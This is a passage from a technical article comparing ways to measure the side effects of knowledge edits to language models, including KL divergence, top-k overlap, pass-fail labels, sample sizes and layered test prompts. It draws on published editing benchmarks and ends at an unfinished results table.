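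The forward KL from the original model to the final one can exceed the sum of the forward KLs for the individual edits. Suppose a first edit lowers a token's probability from 50% to 10%, a second lowers it to 1%, and all other tokens are grouped as a single outcome. The two edits have forward KLs of 0.51 and 0.14 nats, but the forward KL from the original model to the final one is 1.61 nats. A tester who compares each edited model only with the one just before it could therefore approve a series of small changes that together move the model far from the original.

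### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap ignores the probabilities and compares lists. Let A be the set of the original model's k most likely next tokens and B the edited model's set. The overlap is

|A ∩ B| / k,

the share of the original list that is still on the new one. Liu and colleagues proposed it as a measure of specificity because people find a percentage easier to interpret than a number of nats.

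If no single token among "all others" reaches a probability of 0.02 in either model, the original model's top three tokens are Paris, Rome and Lyon, and the edited model's are Paris, Rome and Vatican. The top-3 overlap is therefore two thirds.

Liu and colleagues show that one minus the top-k overlap is a distance between the two sets. Each set can be written as a row of ones and zeros over the vocabulary, with a one for every token in the set. In the example, the two rows differ in two places, Lyon and Vatican, whereas sets with no token in common would differ in six. The distance is therefore two sixths, or one third, which equals one minus the overlap. The measure is symmetric and runs from 0 to 100%. It ignores the order of the tokens within a set and the size of their probabilities, so probabilities near zero have no effect unless they bring a token into the top k.

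Top-k overlap compares only which tokens are in the top k, not their probabilities, so it can miss some large changes and exaggerate some small ones. If the original model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 and the edited model gives the same two 0.999 and 0.0005, the top-2 overlap is 100%, although forward KL is about 3.1 nats. This example shows that agreement on the top k does not bound the divergence among the tokens that matter most, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. Conversely, if the tokens ranked k and k + 1 are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can swap them and lower the overlap by 1/k.

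A larger k doesn't always make the test stricter. In the Eiffel Tower example, the overlap is 100% for k = 1 and k = 2, 67% for k = 3, and 100% again for k = 4, because both lists then include Lyon and Vatican. Liu and colleagues describe varying k as a smooth approach to a continuous measure. A larger k does allow more possible scores on each prompt, but once k covers the whole vocabulary, the overlap is always 100% and can't detect any change.

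With k = 1, each prompt gets a yes-or-no label for whether the two distributions have the same most likely token. A top-1 overlap of 77% means that these tokens match on 77% of the prompts.

### Measuring only part of the change

An edit is supposed to change the answer to the edited prompt, so a large distance there is not a fault. But the edit may also disturb the probabilities of other tokens on that prompt, and a distance over the full vocabulary mixes the two effects. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) separates them with three versions of forward KL.

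Prompt KL and target KL both compare the two models' predictions on a prompt and its answer, using teacher forcing, but they cover predictions of different tokens. In "The Louvre is in Rome", with one token per word, prompt KL covers the predictions of "Louvre", "is" and "in". Target KL covers the prediction of "Rome", which each model makes after reading "in". If the answer has several tokens, target KL covers all of them. Each reported figure is an average over tokens, so longer texts count for more.

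Non-target KL is the forward KL between the two distributions after removing the answer token from both and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If an edit raises the answer, Rome, from 10% to 55% and halves the probability of every other token, the other tokens keep their proportions and non-target KL is zero. If the edit also changes those proportions, for example by making Vatican more likely relative to Paris, non-target KL is positive.

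The full divergence splits exactly into two parts. If p and q are the answer token's probabilities in the original and the edited model, then

full KL = [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + (1 − p) × non-target KL.

The bracket measures how much probability shifts between the answer token and all other tokens. Jeong and colleagues report non-target KL only for edited prompts and rewordings of them, but the split also works on unrelated prompts. For the Eiffel Tower prompt with Rome as the answer token, the bracket is 0.037 and non-target KL is 0.140. Multiplying non-target KL by 0.9 gives 0.126, and adding the bracket gives a total of 0.163. About three quarters of this side effect comes from probability moving among the other tokens, and about a quarter comes from the edit's answer spreading to a new subject.

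Jeong and colleagues compared several editors after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their own editor, KLOD, fine-tunes a single weight matrix. It stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85, and penalises non-target KL and prompt KL during training. LocFT-BF fine-tunes the same matrix without these penalties, and UltraEdit computes its weight changes directly, without training.

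| Editor | Edited prompt: prompt KL | Edited prompt: target KL | Edited prompt: non-target KL | Unrelated prompt: prompt KL | Unrelated prompt: target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 0.031 | 4.942 | 0.147 | 0.135 | 1.126 |
| UltraEdit | 3.470 | 4.962 | 4.650 | 3.218 | 4.521 |
| LocFT-BF | 2.697 | 15.936 | 8.967 | 2.481 | 10.135 |
| ROME | 16.597 | 14.312 | 14.308 | 15.143 | 13.911 |

KLOD and UltraEdit have almost the same target KL on the edited prompts (4.942 and 4.962 nats), but they change the output distribution in very different ways. By the formula above, shifts in probability among the other tokens can account for at most 0.147 nats of KLOD's KL, so nearly all of it comes from the new answer becoming more likely. For UltraEdit, such shifts can account for up to 4.650 nats. The success rates fit this reading, since the new answer's tokens rank first 99.7% of the time after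 KLOD and 35.9% of the time after UltraEdit.

KLOD scores low on the edited prompts partly because it was trained to minimise those quantities on those prompts. The unrelated prompts are a fairer test, and on them its target KL is still about a quarter of UltraEdit's. KLOD's advantage is less consistent on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On unrelated prompts, UltraEdit had a lower prompt KL than KLOD (0.188 against 0.261) but a higher target KL (2.985 against 1.538). Two testers comparing the same pair of models could therefore disagree about which editor had done less damage if they measured KL at different positions.

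Leaving the answer token out of the KL divergence also helps in training, because full KL penalises the change that the edit is meant to make. When Jeong and colleagues dropped the prompt penalty and replaced non-target KL with full KL at the answer positions, the edited model's top token on unrelated prompts matched the original's 32.9% of the time instead of 41.3%.

Non-target KL can overstate side effects on edited prompts. A model that has really learned to place the Louvre in Rome might reasonably give more probability to "Italy" as the next word too. Non-target KL counts that increase as a side effect, although it is arguably part of the edit.

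The measures differ in the changes they pick up and in the data they need:

| Measure | Catches best | Can miss or distort | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Outputs the original produced and the edited model has nearly lost | Understates new outputs; one lost token can dominate | Both models' probabilities, including very small ones |
| Reverse KL | Outputs the original almost never produced | Understates lost outputs; one new token can dominate | The same |
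| Jensen-Shannon | Large relative changes in either direction | Harder to interpret; small changes give very small values | Both models' probabilities |
| Total variation | The total probability that has moved | Gives no extra weight to rare outputs | Both models' probabilities; tiny ones matter little |
| Hellinger | New or lost outputs, without letting one dominate | Has no simple reading as a share of outputs | Both models' probabilities |
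| Top-k overlap | Changes in which tokens are the leading candidates | Probability sizes, order within the list, everything below rank k | Only the two lists of top tokens |
| Prompt KL | Drift in predictions while the model reads the prompt | Changes in the answer | Probabilities at every prompt position |
| Target KL | Changes where the answer appears | Mixes intended and unintended change on edited prompts | A fixed answer, fed to both models |
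| Non-target KL | Reshuffling among the other tokens | Spread of the edit's own answer; may count consequences of the edit as damage | A known answer token to leave out |

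## Why a pass-fail label discards information, and when that does not matter

A tester might sample a next token from each model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and record only "Paris" or "not Paris". Rome, Vatican, Lyon and every other token then get the same label, so an edit that moves probability from Lyon to Vatican doesn't change how often each label is expected to occur. Sorting outputs into labels can reduce the measured distance between two models but never increase it, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

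### The data-processing inequality

Let P′ and Q′ be the two models' distributions over labels, so that P′(a) is the sum of P(v) over all tokens v with the label a. Then

D(P′‖Q′) ≤ D(P‖Q).

The proof needs only the log-sum inequality, which Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, state for any nonnegative numbers pᵢ and qᵢ:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ (Σ pᵢ) ln(Σ pᵢ / Σ qᵢ).

We apply the log-sum inequality to the tokens that share one label. The left side is what these tokens contribute to the full KL divergence, and the right side is what their label contributes to the KL divergence between the label distributions. Summing over all labels shows that the KL divergence between the label distributions is at most the full KL divergence.

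*Information Theory and Statistics* proves the same inequality for every f-divergence, which is any measure of the form Σ Q(v) f(P(v)/Q(v)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t ln t gives forward KL, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance also have this form. The inequality holds even if the labelling is partly random, as when a language model judges the answers and sometimes makes mistakes, provided the judge treats both models' outputs alike.

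The two sides of the log-sum inequality are equal only if the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is the same for every i. A label therefore loses nothing if the edit multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens that share it by the same factor. "Not Paris" is far from meeting this condition, since the edit doubled the probability of Rome, multiplied Vatican's by 7.5 and cut Lyon's by more than a third. The KL divergence between the labels is

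0.60 ln(0.60/0.42) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.58) = 0.065 nats,

compared with 0.163 nats for the five outcomes, so the label loses 60% of the divergence. Total variation falls less, from 0.23 to 0.18.

The label "Rome or Vatican" would lose much less information. Its KL divergence is 0.138 nats, or 85% of the original value, which is the most that any split of the five outcomes into two groups can keep. It also keeps all of the total variation.

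Liu and colleagues attribute the insensitivity of pass-fail scores to this kind of information loss, which they compare to training a small model on a larger one's single answers instead of its full probabilities. The data-processing inequality partly supports them, since labelling sampled outputs cannot add information. But it sets no minimum on the loss, which in this example ranges from 15% to nearly all of the information, depending on the label.

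### Labels that change only at a threshold

Under greedy decoding, the Eiffel Tower label doesn't change, because both models write "Paris". The original model gives Paris a lead of 50 percentage points over Rome, and the edited model gives it a lead of 22. The edit removed more than half of the lead, but the most likely token changes only if the edit removes all of it.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* measures the margin as the difference between the log probabilities of the top two tokens. Paris's margin falls from 1.79 to 0.74 nats. A shift that widens the margin cannot put the runner-up ahead, however large the shift is. Where the margin was below one nat, compression narrowed it about as often as it widened it, so roughly half of those shifts could not have put the runner-up ahead.

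The same paper derives an estimate of how often the most likely token changes over a large set of predictions. The estimate is half the average size of the margin shift, multiplied by the density of predictions with a margin near zero. If 2% of prompts have a margin below 0.1 nats, this density is about 0.2 per nat. An edit that shifts margins by 0.1 nats on average would then change the most likely token on 0.2 × 0.1 / 2, or 1%, of the prompts. The most likely token would stay the same on the other 99%, although their probabilities would also change. The estimate assumes that shifts are small, go in both directions equally often and do not depend on the size of the margin.

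A threshold is therefore a more serious problem with few prompts than with many. On 100 prompts, this edit would change about one label, which is easy to miss. On 10,000 prompts with varied margins, it would change about 100, and an edit half as strong would change about 50. A large test set contains some prompts close to the threshold, so the number of changed labels reflects even shifts that are too small to change the label on most prompts.

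Near the threshold, a greedy label can even exaggerate a change. If an edit moves two tokens from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. A tester would need thousands of samples to notice the change, but greedy decoding reveals it with one response from each model because it always picks the more probable token. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which covers labels computed from a sampled token, because greedy decoding selects its token from the probabilities themselves.

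*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about both sides of this threshold. As the temperature approaches zero, the information a sampled token gives about a small change in the model's parameters goes to zero if there is a single most likely token, but grows without limit for almost every kind of parameter change if two or more tokens tie for first place.

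The case of two tokens shows why. If p is the first token's probability at temperature τ, the information a sample carries about a small change in the gap between the two logits is p(1 − p)/τ². If the tokens are tied, p is one half at every temperature, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises this value from 0.25 to 25. If the first token is instead six times as likely as the second at temperature 1, as with Paris and Rome, the same change makes it about 60 million times as likely, and the value falls from 0.12 to about 0.000002.

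Chauvin and colleagues used this result to detect changes in commercial models when a tester can see only the output tokens. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. The model's top answers to these inputs are nearly tied, so a later change in how often each answer appears suggests that the model has changed. On a benchmark of slightly altered models, they detected changes about as well as methods that read log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only tokens. Single-token outputs can therefore match probabilities for detecting that a model has changed. But testers can learn little from a near tie on a random input about whether the change affected anything users care about.

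### How many samples each label needs

Testing with pass-fail labels takes more samples because the labels discard information. A tester who can read both models' probabilities can compute the distance between their output distributions on a prompt without sampling, but one who sees only sampled tokens has to draw enough of them to tell a real shift from chance.

The usual tool is a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. Testers commonly set it at the 5% level, so that it raises a false alarm for 5% of unchanged models, and want 80% power, so that it detects a real change four times out of five. With n tokens from each model, the approximate strength of the evidence is n × S, where

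S = Σ (P(v) − Q(v))² / (P(v) + Q(v)).

For 80% power, n × S has to reach 7.85 if there are two outcomes and 11.94 if there are five. The requirement rises with the number of outcomes because each one adds its own random variation. Dividing it by S and rounding up gives the sample sizes for the Eiffel Tower prompt:

| What the tester records | Original model | Edited model | Forward KL | S | Samples per model |
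|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris or not | 60% | 42% | 0.065 | 0.065 | 122 |
| Vatican or not | 2% | 15% | 0.099 | 0.109 | 73 |
| All five outcomes | – | – | 0.163 | 0.172 | 70 |
| Rome or Vatican, or neither | 12% | 35% | 0.138 | 0.147 | 54 |

The probability of "Paris" changed by 18 percentage points and that of "Vatican" by 13, but detecting the change with the Paris label takes many more samples. The count of "Paris" varies a lot between samples from the same model, whereas an outcome with a probability of 2% rarely appears often enough to be mistaken for one with a probability of 15%.

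The best two-way label needs fewer samples than the full comparison, although it contains less information. S is an f-divergence, so merging outcomes can only lower it. But merging also lowers the strength of evidence that the test requires. Recording "Rome or Vatican" lowers S by 15% and the required evidence by 34%, so the test needs fewer samples.

For small changes, S is close to the KL divergence, which matches a general approximation in *Information Theory and Statistics*. The sample size for a two-way label is therefore roughly 8 divided by its KL divergence in nats. Halving a small shift in probability divides the KL divergence by four and so quadruples the number of samples needed. The change from 51% to 49% needs nearly 10,000 samples from each model.

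Recording outcomes in finer detail can make the test weaker. If "all others" in the example is split into 16 separate tokens whose probabilities all fell in the same proportion, S stays the same because the extra detail adds no further change. But the requirement rises, so the test needs about 120 samples instead of 70, which is about as many as "Paris or not" needs. With 96 such tokens, the formula gives about 235 samples.

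The formula is doubtful at that point, because the chi-square approximation relies on reasonably large counts and each of the 96 tokens would appear less than once on average in 235 samples. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of which would never appear in the sample. *Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions* (2017) proposes a different test for such data, where most counts are 0, 1 or 2. *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) confirms that chi-square and likelihood-ratio tests can have poor power when there are very many categories, but also shows that carefully designed tests can do well. The loss of power therefore comes partly from the standard tests, and a tester can reduce it without returning to a pass-fail label.

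The figure of 54 samples also assumes that the tester chose the label before seeing any output. There are 15 ways to sort five outcomes into two groups, and a tester who tries them all and reports the most striking result will falsely flag far more than 5% of unchanged models. One remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by 15 for each test. The "Rome or Vatican" test then needs about 97 samples to reach 80% power, more than the 70 that the five-way comparison needs, so a two-way label saves samples only if the tester knows in advance which outcomes to group together.

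Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a continuous measurement to divide patients into "high" and "low" groups. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts a cutpoint as unbiased if it is the median or another percentile fixed in advance, but warns against choosing the cutpoint that gives the smallest p-value.

A tester can predict some side effects from the edit and choose a label to match. For example, a tester could expect the Louvre edit to affect words related to Rome, and so choose "Rome or Vatican" before running either model. CounterFact's comparison score relies on similar reasoning. But this reasoning would not lead a tester to check whether the edit had also damaged the model's arithmetic. A general comparison is better for finding side effects that nobody predicted, even if it needs more samples.

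### Why the more informative measure can be the less relevant one

A distance between whole output distributions counts every change in probability, whether or not it matters. Suppose the prompt is "The maximum number of tablets per day is" and the correct answer is eight. The original model writes "eight" 60% of the time, "8" almost 40% of the time, and "eighty" 0.01% of the time. One edit swaps the probabilities of "eight" and "8", which changes only how the number is written. A second edit raises the probability of "eighty" from 0.01% to 1% and lowers those of the other tokens in proportion.

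Forward KL is 0.081 nats for the first edit, which is harmless, and 0.0095 nats for the second, which makes a dangerous answer a hundred times as likely. By this measure, the harmless edit is more than eight times as large. Reverse KL and total variation also rank it as larger. Testing whether the most likely token changed does no better, because that token changes after the first edit but not after the second.

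A label for whether the number is above eight gives the right result for both edits. The first edit leaves the probability of such a number unchanged, while the second raises it from 0.01% to 1%. The label also preserves all 0.0095 nats of the second edit's KL divergence, because that edit changed the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor. The label's main advantage is that the spelling change does not affect it. A harm label also distinguishes an edit that makes the dangerous answer more common from one that makes it rarer, whereas KL divergence is positive in both cases.

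A tester can choose which event to measure without reducing the result to pass or fail. If the tester can read the token probabilities, they can add up the probabilities of all tokens for numbers above eight, which gives 0.01% for the original model and 1% for the edited one. This total measures exactly the harm of concern, with no threshold or sampling error. It also reveals the change on a single prompt, whereas a tester who samples would need hundreds of responses from each model to see such a rare event reliably.

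Splitting a continuous measurement like this into two categories is known to reduce statistical power. *Checking assumptions*, an article on how health researchers analyse sex and gender, gives the example of two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.4. Splitting one of them at its median loses as much power as discarding 36% of the data, and the loss grows as the cut moves away from the centre. A tester would lose power in the same way by computing a distance for each prompt and then recording only whether it was above some limit. The REMARK guidance accepts that decisions may require categories but considers them unnecessary for the statistical analysis. By that standard, a tester should keep the probabilities throughout the analysis and apply a threshold only when deciding whether to accept the edit.

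Using a threshold earlier can make sense when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues that a continuous model can become unstable when few patients have the outcome of interest. Thresholds based on clinical reasoning and fixed in advance may then be a reasonable compromise, and they are easier to use at the bedside. Similarly, a coarser record makes better use of the 54 samples in the Eiffel Tower example because the tester already knows which difference to look for.

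For longer answers, a tester often has to use labels. Dangerous advice about tablets can take countless forms, so nobody can list every harmful response and add up the probabilities. Instead, the tester can sample responses from both models and have a person or another model judge each one. The result depends on how well the judging rule matches the harm. A rule that checks only for the word "eighty" would miss "80", as well as a response that tells the reader to take ten tablets every hour.

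## Choosing the prompts on which the two models are compared

ROME and MEMIT change the model's output on a prompt only through Δk, the shift in an edited layer's output. If Δk is zero at every position, the later layers receive the same input as before and both models give the same next-token distribution. Every distance between the two distributions is then zero, so comparing the models on that prompt cannot detect a side effect.

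The shift is largest where the text names the edited subject, for example at the word "Louvre" after an edit that moves the museum to Rome. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts name other subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower, so they test whether the edit spreads to similar subjects, but not how it affects the rest of a text that mentions the Louvre.

### Putting the edited fact in front of the prompt

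Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that after the Louvre edit, mentioning the museum led GPT-2-medium to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called this the problem of "loud facts" and built a test, CounterFact+, to measure it. For each of CounterFact's 21,919 records, they made the edit on its own and ran the neighbourhood prompts in two versions. For example, one record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The original version of one of its prompts is "The native language of Montesquieu is". The new version adds a sentence stating the edit before the prompt, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." The correct continuation of both versions is "French".

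They tested GPT-2-medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME and constrained fine-tuning, which trains a single layer and limits how far each weight can move. They also tested MEMIT on the two larger models. They reported CounterFact's comparison score on these prompts, called the neighbourhood score, and the forward KL from the original model, which they introduced as a measure of specificity. The table gives the results for GPT-J.

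| | Score, original prompts | Score, edit sentence added | KL, original prompts (× 10⁻⁶) | KL, edit sentence added (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

The added sentence lowers the score even without an edit, possibly because models tend to repeat words they have just read. A fair comparison therefore uses the unedited model's score on the same prompts. On the original prompts, the edited models scored at most 4 points below the unedited model. With the edit sentence added, the gap grew to 30 points for ROME, 23 for MEMIT and 9 for constrained fine-tuning.

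KL makes this correction automatically because it compares the edited and original models on the same prompt, including the added sentence. For GPT-2-medium after constrained fine-tuning, adding the sentence cut the score from 0.52 to 0.21, but the unedited model's score fell almost as much, from 0.75 to 0.46. KL stayed at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

But switching to KL would not have exposed the problem on the original prompts, where KL also ranked MEMIT as the least damaging editor of GPT-J. Adding the edit sentence to the prompts exposed it under either measure, with constrained fine-tuning ranked least damaging and ROME most damaging. The two measures disagree on GPT-2 XL, where the score on the new prompts favours constrained fine-tuning (0.38 against 0.32 for MEMIT) and KL slightly favours MEMIT (9.0 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.5 × 10⁻⁶). Constrained fine-tuning does worse than the other two editors when a prompt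 rewords the edited fact, so it is not the best overall.

The prompts in CounterFact+ depend on the edit, so a tester has to know what was edited before writing them. An outside auditor who samples text from a fixed bank of prompts usually doesn't know this.

### The size of the reported KL values

The KL values in this experiment are too small to be sums over the vocabulary in nats, as the paper's other results prove. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also report the average probability of the correct token minus that of the edit's token. With the edit sentence added, this difference was 0.11 for unedited GPT-J and −0.12 after ROME, a shift of 0.23. The difference between two tokens' probabilities can shift by at most twice the total variation, so total variation averaged at least 0.115. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL must then be at least 2 × 0.115², or 0.026 nats, which is more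 than a thousand times the reported value of 0.000018.

The likely explanation is that the code averaged the terms of the KL sum over the vocabulary instead of adding them. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, its KL function takes such a mean by default and does not return the true divergence. Multiplying by GPT-J's vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens, gives roughly 0.18 nats for ROME on the original prompts and 0.9 with the edit sentence, and 0.05 and 0.5 for MEMIT. These values are plausible, since Liu and colleagues measured 0.015 to 0.552 nats on CounterFact neighbourhood prompts after 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The averaging is an inference from the numbers, and the paper does not mention it. It would not affect the rankings or the ratios within a model, because it divides every value by the same number.

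### How the edit reaches the rest of the text

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer and larger models, using 1,683 facts, and added prompts about a different property of the edited subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, "The color of Eiffel Tower is" should get the same answer as before. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the answer introduced by the edit.

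| Model | Editor | Neighbour | Neighbour, edit sentence added | Same subject, other property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| | ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| | MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| | ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| | MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | None | 80.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
| | ROME | 72.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
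| | MEMIT | 77.5 | 16.2 | 35.2 |

On Llama 3, ROME and MEMIT score almost the same on the ordinary neighbourhood prompts but differ by 22 points when the edit sentence is added. Using a larger model does not solve the problem either. The 20-billion-parameter model did worst with the edit sentence added, although Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen preliminary signs that larger models are less affected.

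The same-subject prompts show that a KL penalty may protect only a narrow set of predictions. ROME penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", but the edited GPT-J preferred the correct answer about another property of the edited subject only 11.9% of the time. It often gave the edit's answer whatever the question, such as "New York" for the tower's colour.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the damage to attention, the part of each layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The edited layer writes an altered value at the subject's last token, and some attention heads then draw on that token far more than before. To check this, they ran the edited GPT-J with attention weights copied from the original model in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the edit's answer fell by 54.0% on one of the two new prompt types and by 89.6% on the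 other. The shift in attention also explains why ordinary neighbourhood prompts miss the damage, since they don't contain the edited token.

Their remedy limits such shifts in attention during editing. When it was applied to ROME on GPT-J, the score with the edit sentence rose from 30.4% to 49.4% and the same-subject score from 11.9% to 27.8%. The ordinary neighbourhood score rose only from 80.3% to 80.9%, so a tester who relied on it would have seen almost no benefit.

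### Related facts that should change

Prompts closely related to the edit are the most likely to reveal a side effect, but the edit should change some of their answers. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these implied changes ripple effects. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should change too.

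The RippleEdits benchmark uses facts from the Wikidata database and sorts its test questions by how an edit should affect the answer. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson, which is Prince's full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It also follows logically that Carminowe has Prince as a sibling. But the model's answer about Prince's mother should stay the same, and it should still list Tyka Nelson as his sister.

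A distance from the original model has no clear meaning on questions whose answers should change. A distance of zero looks like perfect specificity but means that the edit failed to carry over, and a large distance may come from either the right new answer or a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that GPT-2 failed after editing with ROME. The model still gave the old answer on 27% of them, and on the rest it declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated. KL divergence could be as high for those other failures as for a correct update. A pass-fail test is better suited to questions whose answers should change, because it compares the model's output with a recorded answer.

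The questions about unaffected properties, such as Prince's mother, are well suited to measuring the distance between the two models' output distributions, because they name the edited subject and any change is unwanted. Edits can also heavily damage the answers to these questions. Cohen and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and GPT-2 answered only 37.6% of these correctly after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT.

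Sorting questions this way is difficult. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations and say it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect. A prompt can also depend on the edit without naming the edited subject. For example, "The most visited museum in Paris is" does not mention the Louvre, but its answer should change if an edit moves the Louvre to Rome.

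There may be no settled answer to how an edit should affect some other facts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that an animal is a vertebrate, not an invertebrate. This should change the probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Or suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both could now be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit does not determine which.

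Hase and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with an ideal reference instead of with the original model. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probabilities that a rational reader of those sentences should hold after learning the new fact. A wanted change therefore lowers the distance to the reference, and a missing one raises it. The edited models' probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones. The method works only in this artificial setting, because nobody can compute the ideal probabilities for a model trained on ordinary text. For those models, a tester has to keep the original as the reference and measure the distance only on prompts whose answers should clearly stay the same.

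### Testing in layers

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* tests for side effects at three levels, from contexts close to the edit to general text. Its edits stop a model from reproducing a memorised passage by making some of the passage's tokens less likely. Side effects are therefore most likely in other sentences where one of those tokens is the correct next word.

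The closest layer consists of such sentences, called same-target controls. For each suppressed token, the researchers took up to 20 positions in other texts where that token comes next, and excluded any sentence that shares six consecutive tokens with the memorised passage. They counted only positions where the unedited model predicted the token correctly. The middle layer uses 20 random contexts per edit and measures forward KL over the whole vocabulary. The broadest layer measures the model's average loss on Wikipedia text and its accuracy on three question sets.

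The table compares the paper's method, which makes at most 5 or 20 weight-vector updates per passage, with REVS, an older method that makes hundreds. The researchers restored the original weights after each edit.

| Model | Method | Same-target predictions lost | KL on random contexts (nats) | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 5 updates | 19.3% | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
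| | 20 updates | 53.3% | 0.0023 | 0.0051 |
| | REVS | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 updates | 4.3% | 0.0024 | 0.0000 |
| | 20 updates | 16.0% | 0.0148 | 0.0007 |
| | REVS | 12.4% | 1.0619 | 0.8737 |

With 20 updates, OLMo-7B lost more than half of its correct same-target predictions, but KL on random contexts was only 0.0023 nats, and accuracy on the three question sets fell by at most about half a percentage point. Averaging over random contexts hides the damage because few of them have a suppressed token as the correct next token. If an edit caused a KL of 2 nats in one context out of a thousand and none elsewhere, the average would be 0.002 nats.

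The two layers use different measures and different contexts, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But the damage showed up in the coarse pass-fail count and barely in the finer KL divergence, so the difference must come mainly from the contexts. Computing KL on the same-target controls too would properly separate the effect of the measure from that of the context.

The broad layers of prompts are still necessary, because a test limited to the suppressed tokens would have understated the damage REVS did to Llama-2-7B. REVS lost fewer same-target predictions than the method with 20 updates, but its KL on random contexts was about 70 times as high, and it cut accuracy on Wikidata questions by 8.8 points. Part of the damage may be due to its settings, which were made for a model with a larger vocabulary.

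Broad damage can also appear only after many edits. The researchers applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B, using up to 5 updates for each and without restoring the weights between edits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.6 and had risen by an average of 1.3 after 50 edits. After all 100, it had risen by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits. A tester therefore has to repeat the broad measurements as edits accumulate.

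A tester can layer prompts for a factual edit in the same way. The examples below are for the edit that changes the Louvre's location to Rome.

| Prompt | Should the answer change? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in the country of" | Yes | Pass-fail against the new answer |
| "The most visited museum in Paris is" | Yes | Pass-fail, if there is a clear new answer |
| "The Louvre opened as a museum in the year" | No | Distance from the original model |
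| "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | No | Distance from the original model |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | No | Distance from the original model |
| Random passages on other subjects | No | Distance from the original model |

The tester should report the distance for each kind of prompt separately, because a pooled average depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. If KL averages 1 nat on 100 prompts about the Louvre and 0.001 nats on 900 random passages, the pooled average is 0.10 nats. Doubling the number of random passages would cut it to 0.05, although the edited model would be the same.

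## How the measures compare on the same edits

To compare the measures fairly, Liu and colleagues scored the same edited models on the same prompts with pass-fail tests, KL divergence and top-k overlap. They used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 CounterFact edits in some runs and 2,000 ZsRE edits in others. They avoided the newest models because those may have seen the test data in training. They applied all the edits in a run as one batch, because successive edits would also change the stored keys and make the effect of the penalty harder to isolate.

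The distances cover one prediction per prompt, the token that comes directly after it. The pass-fail scores cover the whole recorded answer.

### Weakening the penalty step by step

Liu and colleagues varied λ, the weight of MEMIT's penalty, from 150 to 1.5 million in tenfold steps. A sensitive measure of side effects should get worse as λ falls. The results for Llama-3 were:

| λ | CounterFact: comparison score | CounterFact: KL (nats) | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: KL (nats) | ZsRE: top-1 overlap |
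|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
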